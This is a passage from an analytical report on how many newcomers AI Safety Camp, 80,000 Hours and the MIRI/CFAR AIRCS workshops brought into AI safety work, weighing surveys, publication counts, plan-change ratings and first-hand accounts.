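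The third grant was $29,000 for the Toronto camp. By then, Habryka (2019) had contacted more past participants, whose answers were "overall, quite positive". The Toronto camp never met in person, so the organisers had about $29,000 left, which paid for the whole 2021 camp.

He investigated most thoroughly before the last and largest grant, $85,000 in 2021, most of which the organisers used after that year. He surveyed a subset of past participants and talked to some who had since done promising work. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report says he still thought the mentoring was poor. But some alumni reported very large benefits, none reported serious harm, and the least enthusiastic thought the camp was only slightly less useful than what they would have done instead. He had also come to think there was enough demand for several such programmes.

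This is better evidence than testimonials, but respondents had reason to answer favourably because the same fund also paid for independent research. Vojtěch Kovařík, who had worked on a project at the Madrid camp, received $43,000 from it in November 2019 to move into AI safety. Shimi received $60,000 in the round that gave the camp $85,000. Both count as entrants under this report's definition because their work was funded, but Kovařík had also done an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Shimi was already collaborating with a researcher at MIRI.

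### What 101 participants did next

In 2024 the consultancy Arb Research published the only systematic assessment of the camp. The camp's organisers commissioned it and could comment on a draft. Arb's two directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended camps in 2018. Yagudin wrote the report with Sam Holton, who did the investigation independently. Holton expected to find that nearly all participants had been heading for AI safety anyway, and was surprised by how many seemed to be in the field because of the camp.

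Arb looked up 101 participants from camps 4, 5 and 6. It chose these camps because enough time had passed for careers to develop and because all three took place online, which made them easier to compare. About two thirds of the participants had written something about AI or AI safety, even if only a blog post, and nearly half had a publication. Arb found 21 people who had no publications in the area before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it.

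Arb removed those of the 21 who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people who "plausibly changed their career trajectory" towards AI safety. It considered Fabien Roger typical of the eight. He went to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Arb thought the most impactful was probably Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory.

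Arb also sent a survey to participants of every camp, and 24 of the 249 (roughly 10%) replied. Four respondents said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Under the definition used here, those eight are not counterfactual entrants, although the camp may have brought them into the field sooner.

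| Evidence | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First publication in AI or AI safety after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, without people who had research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Called the camp pivotal, among those who replied | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, assuming it was pivotal for nobody else | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Response bias probably makes the 16.7% too high. The 1.6% is based on the assumption that the camp made no decisive difference to any of the 225 people who did not reply. If it had been pivotal for just 5% of them, the total would be about 15 people, or 6%. The 1.6% is therefore a minimum, provided that the four respondents are right about themselves, and the survey gives very little idea how much higher the true figure is.

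Arb preferred the 7.9% figure because looking people up does not depend on who replies. It concluded with 70% confidence that 5–10% of participants would become AI safety researchers because of the camp if it continued in the same form. Arb used the same range to estimate the cost of each new researcher, which is usually quoted as $12,000 to $30,000.

### How much weight the estimate can bear

If future camps resemble the three that Arb studied, 8 people out of 101 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, using a 95% interval. The 70% interval is about 5% to 11%, which is almost exactly Arb's range, so Arb seems to have allowed for chance and almost nothing else. It should have allowed for much more uncertainty, because whether the eight would have entered anyway is much less certain than how many of them there were.

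Arb inferred that the camp had changed someone's course if the person had no research background in the area and later published in it. But a newcomer may already be determined to enter the field. A recent physics graduate who had read about alignment for two years and applied to the camp as a first step would pass Arb's test by later publishing, even if the camp made no difference. Arb acknowledged that people already interested in AI safety might have broken into research without the camp. The test also excludes experienced machine learning researchers, although a camp might turn some of them towards safety.

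As with the fellowship, a comparison with rejected applicants would help. But the organisers rejected only four people in 2020 and 16 in 2021, though they rejected 180 for the 2022 camp. If 5% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place had gone on to publish on AI safety for the first time, most of the 7.9% could not be attributed to the camp. Nobody has published such a comparison.

Publications are also an imperfect sign of a career in AI safety, because counting them misses people who went into policy, engineering or running organisations. Rai Pokorny left a software job at Google and joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. An engineer like that may not publish at all, though Arb thought the camp had played only a small part in Pokorny's move. Ignoring work that grew out of camp projects could even exclude the clearest successes,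 since someone who published only on a continuing camp project would not have counted. Lucius Bushnaq, whom Arb considered the most impactful of the respondents who called the camp pivotal, continued his 2022 camp project with a grant and later joined Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

Counting publications can also overstate how many participants entered AI safety work, because Arb accepted papers on AI in general and someone can publish a paper without taking a job in the field. The count of eight might include someone who wrote a single paper and left, and omit several people with full-time safety jobs. There is no good reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

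Applying Arb's range to 2016–2021 requires further assumptions. About half of the people Arb looked up attended Camp 6, which ran in 2022, and the assessment covers only two of the five camps held in the low-attention years. Camp 6 was also much more selective, accepting 21% of applicants, compared with 59% the year before and 89% in 2020. And Arb could see what people published up to about 2023, by which time ChatGPT was bringing public attention and new jobs to the field. Some participants who took up safety research then might have done so without the camp.

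The assessment doesn't cover the 75 people who went to the camps in Gran Canaria, Prague and Madrid. Holton suspected that people who applied in those years were already more committed, so the camp would have changed them less. One alumnus, commenting on the assessment, thought there could be a large effect in the opposite direction. Encouragement to think of himself as someone who could do this work had mattered most to him, and he guessed that it would be about twenty times more effective in person. The only figure for these camps is from Linsefors's account, which says that at least two participants at Gran Canaria, or 10%, changed their career plans towards AI safety. This describes their intentions a month after the camp, and many of the others had already made up their minds before it began.

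If the 5–10% estimate is right for the first five camps, they brought between 6 and 12 people into AI safety work who would not otherwise have entered it. The true number could easily be two or three.

The report also contains minor inconsistencies. Arb counts four "pivotal" respondents when calculating the rates but mentions five in its examples. Using five would raise the floor from 1.6% to 2.0%. Its total of 101 people does not match the organisers' statistics, in which camps 4 to 6 accepted 104 people and 91 took part, so Arb probably included some who never attended. With 91 as the denominator, 7.9% becomes 8.8%. The report gives the share of participants with a publication as both 48 out of 101 and 48.5%, but 48 out of 101 is 47.5%.

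None of these changes the conclusion. It is more awkward that Leech, who co-founded and runs Arb, the company doing the counting, is both one of the "pivotal" respondents and the report's example of a typical researcher produced by the camp. There is no reason to doubt his account of his own career, but his dual role matters because the lower bound is based entirely on four people, including him.

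### Jobs and organisations

The organisers have also kept a list of positions that alumni later held, which Arb reproduced. It contains at least 47 positions, including 22 jobs, 13 founders' roles and 7 internships. The rest are research scholarships and a contract. Alumni worked at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the list includes some policy work that a search for publications would miss.

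The figure of 47 cannot be taken as the number of people who entered the field, because one person may hold several positions, an internship may not lead to further work in the field, and two of the founders' roles are at Arb itself, which does research on many subjects. The list also covers camps held after 2021. It is incomplete as well, since the organisers rely on hearing from people. For example, they first recorded only some of the alumni at Apollo Research, and raised the number to five and then six after an alumnus corrected them and they checked LinkedIn profiles.

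Those six, who include two of Apollo's co-founders, are the most impressive cluster on the list. Bushnaq and Marius Hobbhahn, who became Apollo's chief executive, attended the camp in 2022, the year before Apollo began. Bushnaq has written that the camp got him into the field and that he knew of no other formal programme that could have taken its place. Hobbhahn's camp project was a survey about what people would want AI systems to be aligned with, which is not much like Apollo's later work. Nobody can tell from the list whether Apollo would exist without the camp. Most of the camp's best-known alumni attended just after the low-attention years.

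### What participants thought they got from it

Early in 2022, Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher with a doctorate in physics, interviewed a sample of participants and mentors from earlier camps, but no one from the camp then under way. He had expected the camp to be useful mainly as a signal to employers. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), he attributed 35% of its value to testing whether one is suited to the work, 30% to signalling and 15% to the research. These figures are impressions, but they fit the limited time available, about a hundred hours of work per camp. Participants mostly wanted to finish something they could be proud of.

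Arb's survey gives some support to the claim about signalling. Of 20 respondents, 14 had mentioned the camp in later applications, and two thought it had been crucial to getting grants or safety jobs.

Counting entrants undervalues the camp if its main use is to let people find out whether they like the work. Some of Steiner's interviewees had decided that alignment research was not for them, which he considered a kind of success. Someone who learns this in ten days instead of two years into a PhD saves both themselves and their supervisor a lot of time, but counts as zero under both Arb's method and the definitions used here.

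Steiner was less worried about mentoring than Habryka. Most mentors could not spare much time, and participants described them as useful but not essential, because the teams made the decisions themselves. But participants may not have known what better mentoring would have given them. More experienced participants seem to have been less satisfied with the camp as a whole. The organisers kept notes on four participants from the 2020 camp who had already published with a researcher at a safety organisation or had similar experience. Two of them guessed that the camp had been a better use of their time than the alternative, and the other two left no clear answer.

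Steiner's most important observation about who would have entered anyway is that participants had typically been thinking about alignment for one to three years before they came. They were skilled and accepted the arguments but lacked research experience. He warned that it was hard to separate the camp's effect from where they were already heading. This agrees with Arb's survey, in which twice as many people called the camp a nudge as called it pivotal. It also makes the lower half of Arb's range more believable than the upper half for the camps Steiner studied.

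### The camp since 2021

The camp grew after the low-attention years but came close to closing. It had accepted money from donors connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and when FTX collapsed in late 2022, the organisers froze about $255,000 in case they had to return it. Early in 2024, during the ninth camp, they announced that it might be the last unless donors paid for a tenth. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion that followed, recorded by AI Safety Camp, one critic saw a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining. The critic said that MATS, a newer programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, had become more prestigious and would attract the stronger candidates. An alumnus of the 2022 camp replied, under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, that MATS could not have done the same for him, and that the camp was designed to work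 without established mentors because they were so scarce.

Donations kept the camp going. The ninth edition had 159 participants and only two organisers, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. The tenth followed in January 2025, and the eleventh ran online from January to April 2026. People with some research experience now propose the projects and choose their team members, so newcomers no longer help pick the topic the way participants did on Gran Canaria. For the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp asked donors for up to $126,000 to cover basic costs, about nine times what the first camp cost.

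## Self-reported career changes: 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours kept more detailed records of its results than the other three programmes. Each year it counted the people who had changed career plans because of its help, mostly by asking them. In 2019 it found that it had often overestimated its role in these changes.

### How advising worked

80,000 Hours had switched from workshops to calls partly because its specialist articles attracted strong candidates. Its main article on AI risk ended by offering to help readers who wanted to work in AI safety. About 3,000 people viewed the article each month, and 80,000 Hours estimated that one or two of them were great candidates for advice. Invitations of this kind brought in 48% of its best applicants, and EA conferences brought in another 23%.

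Staff accepted about a fifth of applicants. 80,000 Hours (2019) said in the notes to its review of 2018 that it considered applicants' chances of entering one of its priority paths, how much they cared about social impact, and how much it could help them. A typical successful applicant had studied a quantitative subject at a leading university and become interested in AI safety by reading the organisation's articles.

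Before the call, applicants wrote out their plans and questions. The adviser helped them narrow down their options, then put them in touch with researchers and pointed them to specific jobs and funding sources. Over half of those who turned to technical AI safety in 2017 had similar backgrounds. They were in their early or mid-twenties, had a quantitative degree and had heard of EA but were not active in it. They found the articles more concrete about what to do next than anything else they had read.

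80,000 Hours published figures for September 2017, which it considered a typical month.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Visited the website | 162,640 | |
| Spent at least five minutes on an article about a career or a global problem | 3,042 | 2% |
| Applied for advice | 225 | 7% |
| Judged to be top-tier applicants | 43 | 19% |
| Received advice | 41 | 95% |
| Expected to make a large plan change within 6 months | about 4 | 10% |
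| Expected to make a large plan change within 18 months | about 8 | 20% of those advised |

The organisation spent $65,000 that month, or about $8,100 for each large change it expected within 18 months. It thought this overstated the cost, because much of the money went on work that would produce results later. The figures cover every cause, not just AI safety, and the last two rows are forecasts. 80,000 Hours recorded seven large changes in September 2017, but most of them came from advice given in earlier months.

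### Points for plan changes

80,000 Hours counted a plan change when someone reported switching career plans because of its help and expected to do more good as a result. Staff rated each change by how much extra good they thought it would do. The scale originally ran from 0.1 to 10, and in 2017 they added ratings of 100 and 1,000.

| Rating | Typical example |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Taking a corporate job to gain skills, with little sign of a plan to use them on a major problem |
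| 1 | Pledging 10% of one's income to charity |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 1,000 | A move like those rated 100, but about ten times as valuable |

A rating of 10 could therefore go to someone who had not yet done any AI safety work. Staff also lowered the rating if they thought the person might have made the same move without 80,000 Hours, so two people who took identical jobs could receive different scores. For these reasons, points cannot be converted into a number of entrants.

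80,000 Hours added up the ratings to get its main measure of success. Suppose that in one year it recorded 100 changes rated 1, ten rated 10 and two rated 100. The total would be 400 points, half of them from two people. If staff then re-rated one of those two at 1,000, the total would rise to 1,300 without any new career changes, and that one person would account for 77% of it.

In 2017, 80,000 Hours gave its first rating of 1,000 to a person it had already recorded the year before. It valued the person's plan change at $20 million in donations, with an 80% range from $700,000 to $60 million, and thought it would have valued it at about $3 million in 2016. This change made up 36% of the estimated value of all 3,200 plan changes in the organisation's history. 80,000 Hours identified the case only by a number in a table, so outsiders cannot tell whether the person worked on AI.

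### Counts from 2016 to 2018

In its annual review for 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) brought the counts for earlier years into line with the new scale.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1 | 653 | 632 | 487 |
| Rated 10 | 16 | 50 | 38 |
| Rated 100 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Rated 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier changes downgraded from 10 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Points added | 1,084 | 2,211 | 1,713 |

Staff originally rated 19 changes from 2016 as 10s, including three that they later moved up to 100. On the original figures, large changes rose from 19 to 50 in one year. Staff had set themselves a target of 40 in June 2017, after dropping an earlier plan to triple the points total. The staff pursuing the target also decided which changes deserved a 10, which is a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is scrupulous.

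The total then fell by 23% in 2018, mainly because no one else received a rating of 1,000. Without that one case, the total would have grown. 80,000 Hours had also removed several prominent requests to fill in its survey, so only 3,909 people responded, down from 6,680 in 2017. It had also lost an adviser for more than six months. Staff thought they had become stricter about awarding a 10, which might have lowered the number of 10s by about 20%, but correcting for this would still leave 2018 slightly behind 2017. They admitted that their advice might have become less effective.

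The ten changes rated 100 equalled the number 80,000 Hours had recorded in its whole history before that, but most of them resulted from work it had done in earlier years. It counted changes in the year it found out about them or raised their rating.

The notes to the 2018 review can be used to check the September 2017 forecast that 20% of the people advised would make a large change within 18 months. 80,000 Hours advised 278 people between June and December 2017. By the end of 2018, these people had made four changes rated 100 and accounted for about 246 other points. Even if all the other points came from changes rated 10, there were only about 24 such changes, so at most 28 people, or 10%, had made a large change. People advised in December had had only a year, and the stricter standard would have excluded a few people, but the forecast was probably too optimistic.

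### Intending to enter AI safety and entering it

80,000 Hours (2016) recorded 32 large career changes in 2015 and 2016, very few of them in AI. Half of the people had joined EA organisations. Two had gone into AI safety research, one was helping to build the field, and one was studying machine learning at graduate school.

By December 2016, 80,000 Hours had identified 46 people with a relevant technical background who were worried about existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future), wanted to do AI safety research, and had changed their plans because of its help. It found a machine learning researcher to mentor them. Two people had taken jobs as a result, one at a leading AI company and the other at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Nearly all of the 46 had therefore not entered the field at that point, though they had not necessarily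 given up, since retraining as a researcher takes years.

Technical AI safety was 80,000 Hours' largest focus in 2017. By the end of that year, over 15 people were at graduate school aiming to do technical safety research because of the organisation. One had published a paper on AI safety and three were working on papers. Another five people had turned to AI policy or strategy. Three were at leading universities and already working with established researchers, and the other two were government employees who planned to concentrate more on AI safety.

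About seven of these 20 or so people had visibly begun work in AI safety. The true number was probably higher, because PhD students with funding for safety research also count, and some people had gone into operations or management at AI research organisations. Students on general machine learning courses do not count, but 80,000 Hours did not separate them from the PhD students funded for safety research. Across all causes, it estimated that 40% of the people whose career changes it counted as large had started to have an impact, and that another 30% had passed a milestone but were still training or building up experience. A year earlier the figures had been 72% and 11%. 80,000 Hours had moved towards research careers, where success takes longer to appear.

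Changes into technical AI safety research declined in 2018 because 80,000 Hours raised the level of ability it recommended, according to *Our mistakes*, its public list of errors. Early that year, some leading people in AI safety told staff that a newcomer should be able to get into one of the world's top three PhD programmes in machine learning. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten, but was not confident enough in the new standard to tell the people it had advised in 2017 that they should change course. It was reassured that machine learning was also good preparation for other careers. Some of the students it had counted as successes may therefore have been training for research jobs they were unlikely to get.

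### Five careers in more detail

80,000 Hours published a few case histories with their subjects' permission. They are a selection of its better results, but they help explain what "because of 80,000 Hours" could mean.

Zac Kenton was doing a PhD in theoretical physics and intended to stay in the subject. He discovered effective altruism through the 80,000 Hours career guide, decided to move into AI safety and worked as a data scientist for a while. An adviser then put him in touch with safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. By the end of 2018 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, based at the Future of Humanity Institute. Carina Prunkl, a philosopher of physics, learned about AI governance from 80,000 Hours and also joined the institute after receiving advice.

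Cullen O'Keefe was already interested in EA but planned to practise law, either in a corporate job to fund large donations or on environmental or prison cases. In 2017 an adviser suggested AI policy and made some introductions. These led to an internship and then a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI, and O'Keefe later arranged a job at OpenAI. Both O'Keefe and 80,000 Hours thought this was quite unlikely to have happened without the adviser's help. Of the published examples, this is the best one of someone who would not have entered the field without advice, because the adviser supplied both the idea and the contacts.

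Ben Garfinkel's case depended largely on personal contact with a staff member, which 80,000 Hours could not offer to every promising student. Robert Wiblin, who worked there, met him at an event at Yale, talked to him over dinner and later recommended that he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Garfinkel got a job at the Global Priorities Project in Oxford, moved in with Wiblin, and joined a Yale research group on the global politics of AI. 80,000 Hours recognised the general problem and judged that only about half of its ten changes rated 100 in 2018 came mainly from articles and advice of the kind it could expand.

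Michael Page was a lawyer who gave away most of his income. He moved to the Centre for Effective Altruism after reading an article by 80,000 Hours about talent gaps, then advised OpenAI on policy and later joined a new think tank working on AI policy. In 2016 he estimated a 50% chance that, had 80,000 Hours not existed, he would still be practising law five years later. He later estimated that it had brought him into this kind of work about two years early. The field may have gained two years of his time, but he counts as at most half an entrant it would not otherwise have had.

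### Who deserves the credit

Most plan changes had a main cause other than advising. Among 39 people with changes rated 10 in 2018 who named the most important influence, 21 chose 80,000 Hours' online research and 12 chose individual advice. A larger share named advice for changes rated 100 (five of 13 people), and four named a conversation with someone in the community. To estimate the effect of advising alone, the organisation suggested dividing the results it recorded among the people it advised by two or three.

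Other organisations often helped the same people as 80,000 Hours, which makes credit hard to assign even with better interviews. 80,000 Hours gave the example of someone who receives 49 hours of help from one group and one hour from another. If the person needed both to change career, each group can truthfully claim the whole change. If either group's help would have been enough, neither can claim any of it. Adding up the counterfactual entrants of several programmes can therefore overstate or understate the number of people who entered because the programmes existed.

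The four programmes have at least one such person in common. Ethan Perez, who won an Open Phil AI Fellowship in 2020, is on the list of career changes that 80,000 Hours (2025) has added to its website since 2023.

### "Overly credulous"

The most serious challenge to the count came from Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which had provided half of the money 80,000 Hours raised in its early 2017 funding round. She contacted some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a significantly smaller role for it than the review had claimed.

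80,000 Hours then rechecked its cases and concluded that it had been "overly credulous" about how easy it is to cause a career change. It called this the most important mistake it found in 2019. Of the 21 changes it had rated 100 or more by the end of 2018, five failed to meet its new standard. Cotra estimated that the 2018 review had overstated the organisation's impact by a factor of two. This estimate is a judgement about value, so it does not mean that exactly half of the people would have made the same move anyway.

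80,000 Hours thought it had been especially optimistic about its effect on people who already had ties to EA, because the movement often helps its members change career without 80,000 Hours' help. Most of the people it advised had such ties. It had also overvalued cases in which it only brought someone into a field sooner. Someone who enters AI safety two years later may arrive with two more years of useful experience, which the old estimates had not properly subtracted.

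People may have given their first answers honestly and without exaggeration. Someone whose adviser had just introduced them to a future employer would naturally say that the advice made the difference. It takes a follow-up question to discover that a friend was about to suggest the same job. 80,000 Hours decided to stop taking such statements at face value and began work on case studies covering other influences and what would otherwise have happened.

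### Replacing the points

80,000 Hours spent about a year of staff time in 2019 designing two new measures. For "top plan changes", staff investigated in depth the small number of cases that they thought accounted for most of the organisation's impact. "Criteria-based plan changes" covered more people and took less judgement to rate.

Todd (2020), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, reported 188 criteria-based career changes and a net gain of 11 top changes, after staff added 12 and removed one that no longer met the criteria. These figures cover all causes, not only AI safety, and cannot be compared with the 50 changes rated 10 in 2017 because the rules were different.

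Benjamin Todd, then the chief executive, also concluded that there were fewer plan changes in both 2018 and 2019 than in 2017. This was disappointing because the organisation's spending had grown from about $770,000 in 2017 to $1.4 million in 2018. His leading explanation was that the website had reached a new audience between 2015 and 2017, and the people who were easiest to help had all come forward at about the same time.

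The dates fit this fairly well. 80,000 Hours reported that annual visitors to its website rose from about 149,000 in 2014 to 514,000 in 2015, and that people took about two years on average to go from first using the site to reporting a large change. Many of the people who reported large changes in the peak year of 2017 had therefore started reading in 2015, at the end of the last burst of publicity about AI. Readership grew again in 2016, so with the same delay, even more people should have reported large changes in 2018, unless the most receptive readers had come first, as Todd supposed. Traffic to the site had stopped growing by 2018.

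80,000 Hours had gained a reputation for caring about little except AI. In early 2020, Brenton Mayer, who worked there, asked several highly engaged members of the EA movement how much they thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers compared with others aimed at improving the long-term future. They guessed two to five times as much as its staff did. The organisation tried to correct this impression, partly through a podcast episode with Ben Garfinkel that aired doubts about EA's focus on AI. Some readers may have moved towards AI safety because they overestimated how strongly 80,000 Hours recommended it, and the counts would include them only if they reported back.

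### More calls, less evidence about careers

Advising expanded quickly from 2021. The organisation's latest review gives these figures, of which the first two years fall within the low-attention years.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Average usefulness, out of 7 | 5.91 | 5.98 | 5.88 | 5.91 | 6.03 |

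In the summary of its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours (2023) said that calls had tripled between 2020 and 2022, but the table shows a fivefold increase. The earlier figure covers calls by the whole one-on-one team, which also did headhunting in 2020, and the organisation has since changed how it tracks some figures. The summary gives figures for podcast listening, clicks on job advertisements and calls, but not for people who entered AI safety. There were no newly rechecked cases either, because staff had last done in-depth case studies in 2020.

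A 2022 user survey provides the closest thing to a count of results for those years. Of 1,021 respondents who said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, 266 had made a "criteria-based plan change", meaning that they had taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. Staff considered 19 of these changes the most impressive. The threshold is low. If the chance were exactly 30% in every case, 80,000 Hours would have caused only about 80 of the 266 changes. The count again covers all cause areas, not just AI safety.

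People who had benefited from 80,000 Hours were also especially likely to receive the survey. 80,000 Hours advertised it widely, but also emailed everyone it had advised, people whose plan changes it had already recorded, and people who had credited it with helping them get a job. Team leaders sent personal messages to those their programmes had helped. This was a sensible way to find success stories, but a poor way to estimate how common they were. Some 61% of respondents had already heard of EA when they came across 80,000 Hours, so it was still hard to separate the organisation's influence from the movement's.

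### Headhunting and the turn to advanced AI

80,000 Hours also tried to fill particular jobs directly. In 2017 one staff member spent three weeks matching people to vacancies, which led to two hires and seven job trials. Headhunting became a regular programme in 2018, and early estimates, based on very small samples, suggested that it achieved at least as much per hour as ordinary advising. The organisation paused it in January 2021 because it had concluded that headhunting was probably less cost-effective than advising and that a small team was running too many programmes.

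80,000 Hours restarted the service in 2023 under the name "sourcing". By mid-2025, staff had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 hires in which the search had made some difference. In 2025 they began using a language model to list candidates, which cut staff time per search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes.

Early in 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It argued that leading companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, that the risks were significant and that few people were working to reduce them (80,000 Hours, 2025). It kept its older articles on other causes available, but the reputation it had tried to correct in 2020 is now roughly accurate.

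According to the latest review, advisers have raised their standard for accepting applicants, which reduced the number of calls by about 20%, and have started approaching talented people who could soon contribute to AI safety. Applicants rate the calls highly, but the ratings have hardly changed since 2020 and do not measure whether anyone changed career.

The review has a stricter test for sourcing. In the first half of 2025, 80,000 Hours found 15 cases of someone taking a job that would probably have gone unfilled otherwise. In each case, the employer had not been considering the person, and the person had not applied by any other route. These people were not necessarily counterfactual entrants, because someone who fills a vacancy at one AI safety organisation may have come from another.

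## First-hand accounts: the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops

AIRCS was partly a course and partly a way for MIRI to find employees. By the end of 2019, the organisers knew of 12 participants who had gone on to jobs or internships in technical AI safety. They did not publish total attendance, so the rate can only be estimated roughly. A man who attended one workshop hoping for a job, which he did not get, wrote a detailed account of the workshop, and the people who ran it replied.

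### Four days in Bodega Bay

The workshops usually took place at a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, on the Californian coast about two hours' drive from Berkeley. Participants had talks, classes, discussions and walks during the day, and MIRI listed games and a night hike among the evening activities. The later workshops had about 15 participants each. For most sessions, the staff split them into smaller groups and taught the same class several times, which left more room for questions.

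About half of the material covered reasoning and half the alignment problem, according to CFAR (2019). The reasoning exercises included double crux, in which two people who disagree look for another question whose answer would change both their minds, and circling, a group conversation in which people describe what they are feeling as they talk. The alignment half covered MIRI's approach and some rival ones, such as Paul Christiano's idea of having people supervise advanced AI systems with help from slightly weaker ones.

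The staff spent so much time on reasoning and feelings because, in their experience, people who start taking the prospect of superhuman AI seriously can become badly disoriented. Some wonder whether they may still spend money on themselves or enjoy an afternoon with friends. Others are unsure whether ordinary moral rules still apply when the stakes are so high. Many participants therefore came to more than one workshop, with months at their usual job or university in between to think things over. In the summer of 2019, MIRI and CFAR also held a workshop only for people who had already attended one.

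At one workshop, a participant asked why the group was spending so much of its four days on circling when the workshop was supposed to be about AI.

### Hiring for a private research project

At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to hire about ten researchers within two years. It had begun a new line of research that year to find foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems built with ordinary machine learning. Much of the work involved writing software, much of it in Haskell, a functional programming language. Functional programmers build programs out of mathematical functions, and many enjoy logic and abstract mathematics, so MIRI had good reason to look for recruits among them.

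In September 2018, MIRI (2018) described the workshops as invitation-only events for potential employees with strong engineering backgrounds. CFAR's *January newsletter* (2019) listed their aims as recruiting for MIRI, building a community of computer scientists who understood the alignment problem, and improving CFAR's own teaching. By then anyone could fill in a form to express interest, and applicants did not need to know anything about AI risk. AIRCS could therefore reach people whom AISC would have missed, because AISC was for those who already accepted the case for alignment research.

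MIRI's secrecy made the workshops more useful to it. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained the decision to keep most research private and acknowledged that this would make new researchers harder to attract and judge. Sharing less work would also leave MIRI fewer chances to try out collaborations with outsiders. At the workshops, spending several days in the same house gave MIRI and the participants some idea of whether they could work together. A year later, MIRI (2019) wrote that its new employees and the people it took on for job trials typically came from AIRCS.

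In the same 2018 update, MIRI stated that it was trying to make research progress, not to build the field. But when it reviewed the year, it listed the AIRCS workshops among its efforts to increase the amount of alignment research in the world, so it evidently saw some value in sending people elsewhere as well as in recruiting its own staff.

Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer who joined MIRI in 2018, was one of its best-known recruits. He had attended eight to ten of the workshops by about the start of 2020. He went partly to find out which ways of talking about AI risk worked with the programmers and mathematicians he knew, because he did not want to give them a wrong impression of MIRI. MIRI said his connections helped greatly with recruiting. A programmer who had never heard of EA might well attend a workshop because Kmett would be there.

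MIRI paid the direct costs and lent some of its researchers as staff. In December 2019, CFAR expected MIRI to reimburse it about $215,000 for AIRCS and a summer programme aimed more at mathematicians, though this was only the amount still outstanding (CFAR, 2019). In February 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $2,652,500 over two years for general support, and MIRI planned to spend some of it on workshops for computer scientists.

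### An applicant at the workshop

The applicant who wrote about AIRCS was a former postdoctoral researcher from France who had worked on logic and automata theory. He applied after a MIRI employee wrote on Facebook that every software engineer in EA who could imagine working at MIRI should apply. He did not consider himself a member of EA, and 80,000 Hours had told him it could not help him.

The process began with an online programming quiz and two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. MIRI then invited him to AIRCS and set him a two-day programming task. MIRI paid him more for two hours of this work than a PhD student in France earned in a day. He still had no clear idea what he would do at MIRI if he got the job.

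The staff encouraged participants to speak openly about their feelings and to practise the reasoning techniques on a personal problem. One participant's main problem was that he needed a job, and the instructor helping him might have a say in whether he got one. He also had to fill in a feedback form about the workshop before he knew the result. About half a week after the workshop, the recruiter told him that MIRI did not want to go ahead.

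One participant was open about thinking the risk from AI was lower than the staff did, and a staff member told him that his questions showed he did not really understand it. Other participants knew far more than he did, including one who was doing a PhD related to AI safety. Some had come out of curiosity. He left without knowing what a programmer could do about alignment, and he had been too embarrassed to ask why MIRI wanted programmers.

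The recruiter confirmed that the workshop had settled the matter. He had guessed beforehand that the applicant knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit straight away, but thought him clever enough to be worth taking a chance on. He agreed that assessing people at such events was awkward and did not know how to do it better. He thought he had warned the applicant about this problem, but the applicant did not remember it. A CFAR staff member added that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI, and that the organisers hoped participants would go into a variety of AI safety careers.

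The two sides agree on the main facts, so the exchange is good evidence of how the hiring worked and why it could put someone off. It is less reliable on details. The applicant reported that one speaker was glad, for safety reasons, that an attempt to simulate a worm's brain had failed, but the speaker replied that he had never believed this. The applicant had also presented one staff member's personal caution about raising AI risk with people as a rule for everyone. The applicant admitted that he was alarmed by how much he had got wrong about an event that lasted only a few days.

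Another reader wrote that AIRCS had left him just as confused, but he had actually attended a different workshop, which CFAR ran in 2016.

A rejected applicant is also an unusual participant. Someone with a secure job and no application pending could have talked about personal problems at AIRCS without worrying about the consequences, and would probably have enjoyed the workshop more. The applicant was still glad he went, and he wrote mainly to tell others in his position what to expect. Many of the people who replied to him worked for MIRI or CFAR, so the discussion includes little from ordinary participants.

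### How many found work in AI safety

AIRCS also had admirers outside the two organisations. A 2019 review of AI safety charities, written for donors, judged workshops of this kind very valuable as a way in for technically talented people, whom its author thought the field badly needed. That opinion doesn't show how many people AIRCS supplied. The evidence on that comes from the organisers.

| Date | What the organisers counted | Number |
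|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 2018 participants who had joined MIRI full-time | 1 |
| May 2019 | 2018 participants who had taken internships at MIRI | 4 |
| August 2019 | Participants who had found new full-time jobs in AI safety | 8 |
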